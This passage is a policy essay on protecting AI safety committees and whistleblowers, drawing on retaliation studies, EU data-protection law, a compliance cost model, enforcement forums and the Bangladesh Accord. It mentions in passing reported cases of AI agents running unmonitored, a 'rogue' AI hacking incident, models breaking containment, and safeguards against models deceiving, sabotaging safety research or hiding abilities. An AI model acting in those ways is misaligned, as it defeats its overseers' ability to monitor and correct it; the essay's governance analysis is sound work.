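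If a court found that a protected disclosure had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employees anyway. The court would want to know how the company had treated others who used Signal with disappearing messages, which Korbak calls standard security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's unpublished file might contain a convincing answer.

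These gaps matter for embedded evaluators, who rely on employees for information. Anthropic has tried to set clearer limits in its new agreement with METR. The Hindustan Times report says Anthropic's staff should share information with METR except for certain categories, such as model architectures. An employee can check a list like that before a conversation instead of guessing what a general warning about sensitive information covers. A law could also add approved evaluators to the people who can receive protected disclosures.

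### How often companies retaliate and employees win

Survey estimates of how common retaliation is vary widely. In a 2017 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, 44 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. In 2020 the figure was 79 percent. The pandemic or changes in how people understood the question may explain part of the increase. Both figures rely on employees' own accounts, and some employees may have thought they were harmed because they reported misconduct when the harm had another cause.

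Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82 percent of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. This rate is probably much higher than the rate for ordinary reports, because the sample contains only serious frauds that became public.

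Few employees won retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley in its early years, even though the burden of proof favored them. Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined claims from the law's first three years in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6 percent of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided and 6.5 percent of those that administrative judges decided. Many lost before anyone weighed the employer's reasons, because they had filed too late or the law didn't cover their employer or complaint. Congress later doubled the filing period from 90 to 180 days.

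The percentages understate what employees received, because some employees settled, and strong cases are probably more likely to settle. Also, some of the failed claims were weak. But Moberly's results suggest that SB 53's narrow definitions could end many cases before the company has to prove anything.

### A data protection officer's job security

Committee members need a different kind of protection because a company can remove them from the committee without firing them. European privacy law offers a model. Many organizations in the EU must appoint a data protection officer, who checks that the organization obeys privacy rules and deals with the regulator. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the officer reports directly to top management, takes no instructions about how to do the job, and must have enough resources for it. The organization may not dismiss or penalize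 the officer for doing the job. An organization that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An employer can still give a neutral reason for a dismissal. The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, saying it was restructuring and giving her work to an outside firm. EU law didn't clearly forbid that, but under German law, an employer that is required to appoint a data protection officer needs serious cause to dismiss them. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may give officers this extra protection, as long as an organization can still remove one who is unqualified or isn't doing the job properly. Germany's top labor court then confirmed that the dismissal was invalid.

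The Court of Justice explained another limit in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), where a company had removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council. The court said that officers can't hold another post in which they decide why and how the organization uses personal data, because they would be checking their own decisions. The German court later upheld his removal. A safety committee would need the same exception for cases such as a member taking charge of a research team whose models the committee reviewed.

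The EU's own institutions appoint their data protection officers for terms of three to five years. They can dismiss an officer early only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent regulator, consents. An AI company could similarly give committee members four-year terms and require an outside body to approve any early removal. A single term would be safer than a renewable one, since members who hope for reappointment may be less willing to challenge management in their last year. However, the committee would regularly lose experienced members.

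Facebook's 2019 order protects privacy committee members by limiting the board's power to remove them. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general about changes to the SSC's authority, but that duty doesn't by itself protect an individual member's seat.

A company could retaliate against an employee on the committee by removing her from it or by penalizing her in her ordinary job, for example with a poor performance review. Someone outside her chain of command should therefore review her pay and any discipline while she serves. Where German law protects a data protection officer's job, the protection continues for a year after the appointment ends. A similar rule would suit employees who return from a safety committee to a team they had criticized.

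Outside members usually worry more about lawsuits than about salaries. If a company loses billions because the committee halted a release, shareholders may sue the members who voted for it. An *indemnity* is the company's promise to cover their legal costs and any damages. Delaware law lets companies indemnify directors who acted in good faith, but much of this protection is optional, so members should get it in a contract before a dispute begins. The contract should also make the company pay legal bills as they arrive rather than after the case ends, when a member may have run out of money.

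Insurance for directors often excludes claims between people covered by the same policy, so a member could be uninsured in a lawsuit against the company. The committee's own lawyer should check for that exclusion. The committee will need legal advice most when management wants its work to stop, so the lawyer's budget should be set a year ahead and kept in an account that management can't freeze.

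## Why an outside forum makes internal escalation credible

A company can protect its committee's members and pay for their lawyer, but management may still ignore their findings if it expects no consequences. What management expects depends on whether the committee would go to a regulator or court, and whether that regulator or court would act.

### When management gives in

An illustrative model combines the two. A fix costs the company C. If management refuses to make it, the committee escalates with probability e, and the forum then acts with probability q. When the forum acts, it forces the company to make the fix and adds a sanction S, such as a fine or a delayed release. Managers who care only about money will comply when

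C ≤ e × q × (C + S)

The right-hand side is the average cost of refusing. Suppose the fix costs $50 million, and management sees a 50 percent chance that the committee will escalate and a 40 percent chance that the forum will then act. The forum then has only a 20 percent chance of acting on a refusal, so the sanction must reach $200 million before complying is cheaper. If the committee is more likely to escalate and the forum more likely to act, a sanction of about $19 million is enough.

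| Chance that the committee escalates (e) | Chance that the forum acts (q) | Sanction needed (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $200 million |
| 90% | 40% | $89 million |
| 50% | 80% | $75 million |
| 90% | 80% | $19 million |

If the forum can order the fix but can't add a sanction, management does best to refuse unless it is certain to lose, because the worst outcome is having to make the same fix later.

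A slow forum makes refusal more attractive. If the company earns an extra $30 million by leaving the violation in place while the forum deliberates, the sanction in the last row has to rise from $19 million to $61 million.

Many managers would fix a violation because they agree with the committee, and others would because they fear bad publicity more than a fine. The model is about managers who are not persuaded by either reason.

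### How the forum affects the committee's nerve

Committee members will be less willing to escalate if they expect the forum to do nothing, but the model leaves out this link by treating e and q as separate numbers. For example, a committee of five might need three votes to escalate. Each member assigns 100 points to getting the violation fixed, and each expects to lose something personally by escalating, perhaps a promotion or a friendship. The five members value these losses at 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90 points.

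When the forum has a 40 percent chance of acting, escalation is worth 40 points on average to each member. Only the two members who would personally lose the least by escalating vote for it, and the motion fails. At 80 percent, four vote for it. Better protection from retaliation can have the same effect. If it halves what each member would personally lose, four vote to escalate even at 40 percent.

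Management can't see these costs, so it has to guess how the vote would go. But it knows whether the forum has acted before. A regulator that ignores one well-documented file may therefore discourage the next committee from sending one.

Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser described the same kind of bargaining in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), an article about divorce. Most divorcing couples settle money and custody themselves, but each spouse knows roughly what a judge would order if the talks failed. A wife who expects a court to award her $1,000 a month has little reason to accept $600, unless a trial would be expensive or she can't bear the risk of losing. So the law affects many couples who never argue their case in court.

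A safety committee has a weaker bargaining position than a spouse. Either spouse can file for divorce, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no right to start a case under the company's agreement with California. Committee members who fear for their jobs may also be more risk-averse than the company, and Mnookin and Kornhauser expected the more risk-averse side to concede more.

### Fines and delayed releases

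Suppose SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation were the only sanction. Management would then agree to a $50 million fix only if the chance that the committee escalates and the forum enforces exceeded 98 percent. Even with the bold committee and active forum in the last row of the table, management would agree to a fix only if it cost no more than about $2.6 million, and that limit falls to $250,000 with the weaker pair in the first row.

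If a court counted the 300 unmonitored agents separately, the penalty could reach $300 million, enough even for the first row. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Penalties of that size can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted each misleading communication separately.

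The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This suits the problem better than a fixed fine because the amount grows with the company's gain from the violation. But that gain would be hard to calculate when the violation happened in a test of a model that nobody had bought.

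A delayed release is likely to be the strongest threat. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a 20-day delay would cost $200 million, the amount required for the weakest pair. A two-day delay would be enough for the strongest pair.

### Regulator, attorney general, court or arbitrator

| Forum | Who can bring a case | Speed | Expertise | Secrecy | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Anyone can send information, but officials decide whether to act | Days to years | Can build up a specialist staff | Usually confidential at first | The orders and fines its law allows |
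| Attorney general | Anyone can send information; the attorney general sues for the public | Months to file, often years to finish | Lawyers who hire experts | Confidential investigation, public lawsuit | Must usually ask a court for penalties and orders |
| Court | Someone with a legal claim, such as a shareholder or a party to a contract | Days for an emergency order, years for a trial | A generalist judge who hears experts | Mostly public | Binding orders and damages |
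| Arbitration panel | Only the parties to the contract | Often a year or more | The parties can choose specialists | Usually private | Whatever the contract allows, with courts to enforce it |

A committee can give information to a regulator or an attorney general without having any right to sue. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, his office invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, the Los Angeles Times reported. The regulator or attorney general controls any resulting case, however, and can drop it. A committee has more control under an arbitration agreement that names it as a party, but few companies would sign one voluntarily.

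Officials can act quickly when the law already gives them the power. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, US export controls led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The halt was costly, though Congress did not design export controls for judging whether a model is safe.

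A regulator can't enforce a law against a problem the law doesn't cover. SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so in the model, q under that law was zero. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

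With several possible enforcers, a case is less likely to depend on one official. Eight states have sued OpenAI separately, each in its own courts, over harm to ChatGPT users. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* notes that their attorneys general come from both parties. Among other things, the states want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that those models are aligned with human values. A company facing that many attorneys general can't expect to satisfy them all by winning over one, though it may also receive contradictory orders.

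The forum's expertise protects the company as well as the public. Suppose the sanction is $200 million and the committee escalates 90 percent of the time. If the forum can recognize a mistaken finding and acts on it only 10 percent of the time, the expected sanction is $18 million, so management can safely refuse a $50 million fix that the rules don't require. If the forum can't tell good findings from bad ones, a large sanction gives the committee the excessive leverage that Braithwaite worried about.

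### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by skipping safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

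OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought that the original text was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow or update it.

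OpenAI cited indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, as evidence that the model lacked this autonomy. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Here the internal safety group's opinion helped the company defend itself. Using the opinion this way is reasonable if the group examined the evidence carefully and was free to disagree. But the group is a staff body that advises the chief executive, and outsiders couldn't read its reasoning. An official would need the group's minutes, the test results and any dissenting opinions before giving its judgment much weight.

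The Midas Project had to work from public documents, but an internal committee could have sent the test results. The committee could also have pressed OpenAI to settle the rule's meaning before the release. An interpretation that a company publishes alongside the model it wants to release deserves more suspicion than one it published six months earlier.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors often answer this way, and for good reasons, but a committee deciding whether to write to them learns nothing about q from the reply. The caption of Bonta's November complaint doesn't cite SB 53. California could help by having officials tell a committee privately, within a fixed period, whether they will act on its file.

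### Directors' duty of oversight

Shareholders can also take directors to court for ignoring a committee. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe the company a duty of oversight. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them about legal compliance. Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors breach the duty if they make no such effort, or if they have a system and consciously fail to monitor it.

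These cases are hard to win. The best-known success for shareholders is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. The company had food safety manuals and government inspections, but its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. Board minutes showed no sign that managers had passed on serious warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The Boeing ruling two years later applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety.

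Safe testing of models is probably mission critical for an AI developer. A safety committee helps the directors by showing that they tried to set up a system to monitor safety, but it also makes ignoring a violation riskier for them. If a board receives a written finding that 300 agents are unmonitored and does nothing, shareholders can later cite it as a warning the directors consciously ignored.

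Courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable for business risks that turn out badly than for lawbreaking by the company. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because shareholders hadn't alleged that the company broke the law. Under SB 53, it can now be illegal for a large AI developer to break its published safety framework, so a committee's finding that the company did so would carry more weight in court than a warning that the framework was too weak.

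A shareholder brings such a case on the company's behalf and normally has to show that the board is too compromised to decide fairly whether to sue. Neither the committee nor a worried member of the public can bring one. Before suing, shareholders can demand certain records, including the minutes of board committees, which is how the Blue Bell plaintiff learned what the directors had discussed. At public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI's business, to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public interest, shareholders must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

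These lawsuits usually come after the harm, and any damages go to the company. Insurers often pay the settlement. The lawsuits give directors a reason to take a finding seriously, but they can't stop a dangerous test planned for next week.

### The draft federal bill

Anthropic proposed a forum that could stop a test or a release. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court in Washington, DC, to halt a dangerous model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

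Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a process in which the Commerce Secretary would have to sign off personally on a detailed case and prove that no milder measure would work. A judge would decide without deferring to the department. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

Independent evaluators would assess developers regularly and would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. This resembles the auditors' duty under Section 10A, but the threshold is far higher. The 300 unmonitored agents would meet it only if an evaluator also concluded that they were about to cause a catastrophe. The draft would therefore do little to help a committee whose board had refused to fix an ordinary violation.

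The draft would also override the state laws that require safety frameworks, outside evaluations and incident reports. Another clause lists states' power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk by law, regulation or court order. Wiblin points out that the leaked text doesn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written the states would keep that power. He and other critics think the drafters meant to take that power away.

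Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, noted that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin observed that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Hashim also objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. He considered the draft much weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act.

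Anthropic's case rests partly on the danger of abuse. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody uses the power. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him at length on his blog, thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the thresholds came from California law and that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. He also pointed to two changes to the draft that followed the summer's incidents. One lets a court stop a company's internal use of a model, and the other requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

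Anthropic has reason to distrust officials with wide discretion. The Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calling Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. Bullock said that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers a president could abuse.

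Anthropic had said in June that Congress shouldn't override state law without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). After the criticism, it promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Wiblin noted that states still couldn't order a halt themselves under this change.

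In terms of the model, the draft threatens a large sanction but makes it unlikely. A 45-day halt of a product that earns $10 million a day would cost $450 million, far more than any fine under SB 53. But one politician has to bring the case, and one court has to agree that catastrophe is imminent. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court. If the secretary brought half of the deserving cases and the judge granted 80 percent of them, q would be 40 percent. A second official who independently brought half of the deserving cases would raise q to 60 percent. The company would still have a judge to protect it from a vindictive official.

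### The Bangladesh Accord

Companies can also create a forum by contract. In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Workers had seen cracks the day before, and managers had ordered them back inside. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, covering about 1,600 factories and two million workers.

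Independent engineers inspected each factory and published a repair plan with deadlines. The Accord trained joint safety committees of workers and managers to look for hazards between inspections, and workers could complain directly to the Accord's staff. A factory that fell behind received a notice and then a warning. If it still did not catch up, all the signatory brands had to stop buying from it.

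The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, for instance through higher prices or loans. If a brand failed to, the unions could complain to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result.

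Most factories fell behind their original schedules, but they had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections when the initial agreement expired in 2018, and about 93 percent by 2021. Nearly 200 factories lost the right to supply the brands.

The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016, alleging that they had failed to make suppliers meet repair deadlines or help them pay for the repairs. The brands objected that the unions couldn't bring the claims yet, but in September 2017 the arbitrators allowed both cases to continue. The first brand settled that December on undisclosed terms. In January 2018 the second agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the agreement, a result Mnookin and Kornhauser would have expected.

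The threat of losing orders probably did more than arbitration to get the factories repaired. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American brands set up a rival program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to arbitrate. It also cut off factories that failed to make progress, and by the end of 2018 it too reported that suppliers had completed 93 percent of the repairs. The comparison is imperfect because both programs' figures are self-reported and their factories differed. The arbitration clause mattered for making the brands keep their own promises.

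An experiment within the Alliance tested outside enforcement of safety committees more directly. Laura Boudreau, in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), randomly chose which of 84 factories would get an early push from their foreign buyers to obey a Bangladeshi law requiring such committees. The buyers' pressure made the committees more active and produced small improvements in measured safety. Only the better-managed factories improved, which fits the findings from Ontario about unwilling employers.

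An AI version could bind large customers, such as banks and cloud providers, to stop buying from a developer that ignored its committee past a deadline. The unions' role would be harder to copy, because somebody outside the industry would need the right to bring a claim and enough money to pursue it for a year or two.

### Whether people would stop reporting internally

An outside channel does not necessarily lead staff to skip internal ones, though executives sometimes raise this objection. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases, so employees have a strong reason to go straight to the agency. Yet in its 2017 annual report, the SEC said that about 83 percent of the award recipients who had worked for the company they reported had first raised their concerns internally or understood that their superiors already knew.

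Award recipients are a small minority of tipsters and may differ from the rest. The SEC also encourages internal reports by considering them when it sets awards. But the Ethics Resource Center found a similar pattern in its broader 2011 survey of American workers. Only 18 percent of those who reported misconduct ever told anyone outside the company, and 2 percent told only outsiders.

The law can unintentionally encourage employees to report to a regulator before telling their employer. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her boss first may therefore have less protection than one who goes to the SEC first. A law for AI committees should protect internal and external reports equally. The committee's own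 power to escalate to a regulator or court poses less of a problem, because the committee can use it only after management has missed a deadline.

### Whether people would stop writing things down

An AI company that expects its committee's file to reach an attorney general might avoid leaving written evidence, as Google did. For years, Google let employees' chats delete themselves after 24 hours unless someone chose to save them, and it taught staff to avoid certain words that might look bad in a lawsuit. In an August 2024 antitrust ruling against the company, Judge Amit Mehta said he was taken aback by how far it had gone to avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants.

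Environmental law offers some evidence against the idea that fear of outsiders stops companies from checking themselves. In the 1990s many American states passed laws to keep companies' environmental audits confidential or shield companies from penalties for violations they disclosed. If fear had been holding companies back, these laws should have led to more audits, but a 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant effect. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) examined a federal program that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed.

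Google's employees were avoiding records they didn't have to make. The rules can require a committee to record its findings, deadlines and votes, so that a missing document is itself a violation. Casual messages between engineers are harder to protect. The committee could leave them out of the file it sends outside unless they are needed to prove the violation, and rely mainly on access logs and test results, which machines produce even when people are afraid to write things down.

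### Whether regulators would be flooded or captured

An outside authority can receive more reports than it can read. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) shows how large fines for failing to report can lead banks to report almost everything, which makes the useful reports hard to find. Braithwaite's criminal penalty for compliance directors who stay silent could have the same effect if the duty to report were vague.

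Safety committees will probably produce far fewer reports, because there are only a few frontier AI developers and each report requires a finding, a missed deadline and usually a vote. Auditors face similar steps under Section 10A and have rarely reported. A new AI regulator is more likely to receive too few reports than too many, at least until it punishes someone for failing to report.

Capture is a more serious risk. Officials may come to share the company's views, especially if they hope to work there or rely on it for technical advice. The same can happen to the evaluators who inform them. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could choose and pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. Cimino said the company was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

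An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the method of payment can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, covers 473 industrial plants that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit when they were above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.
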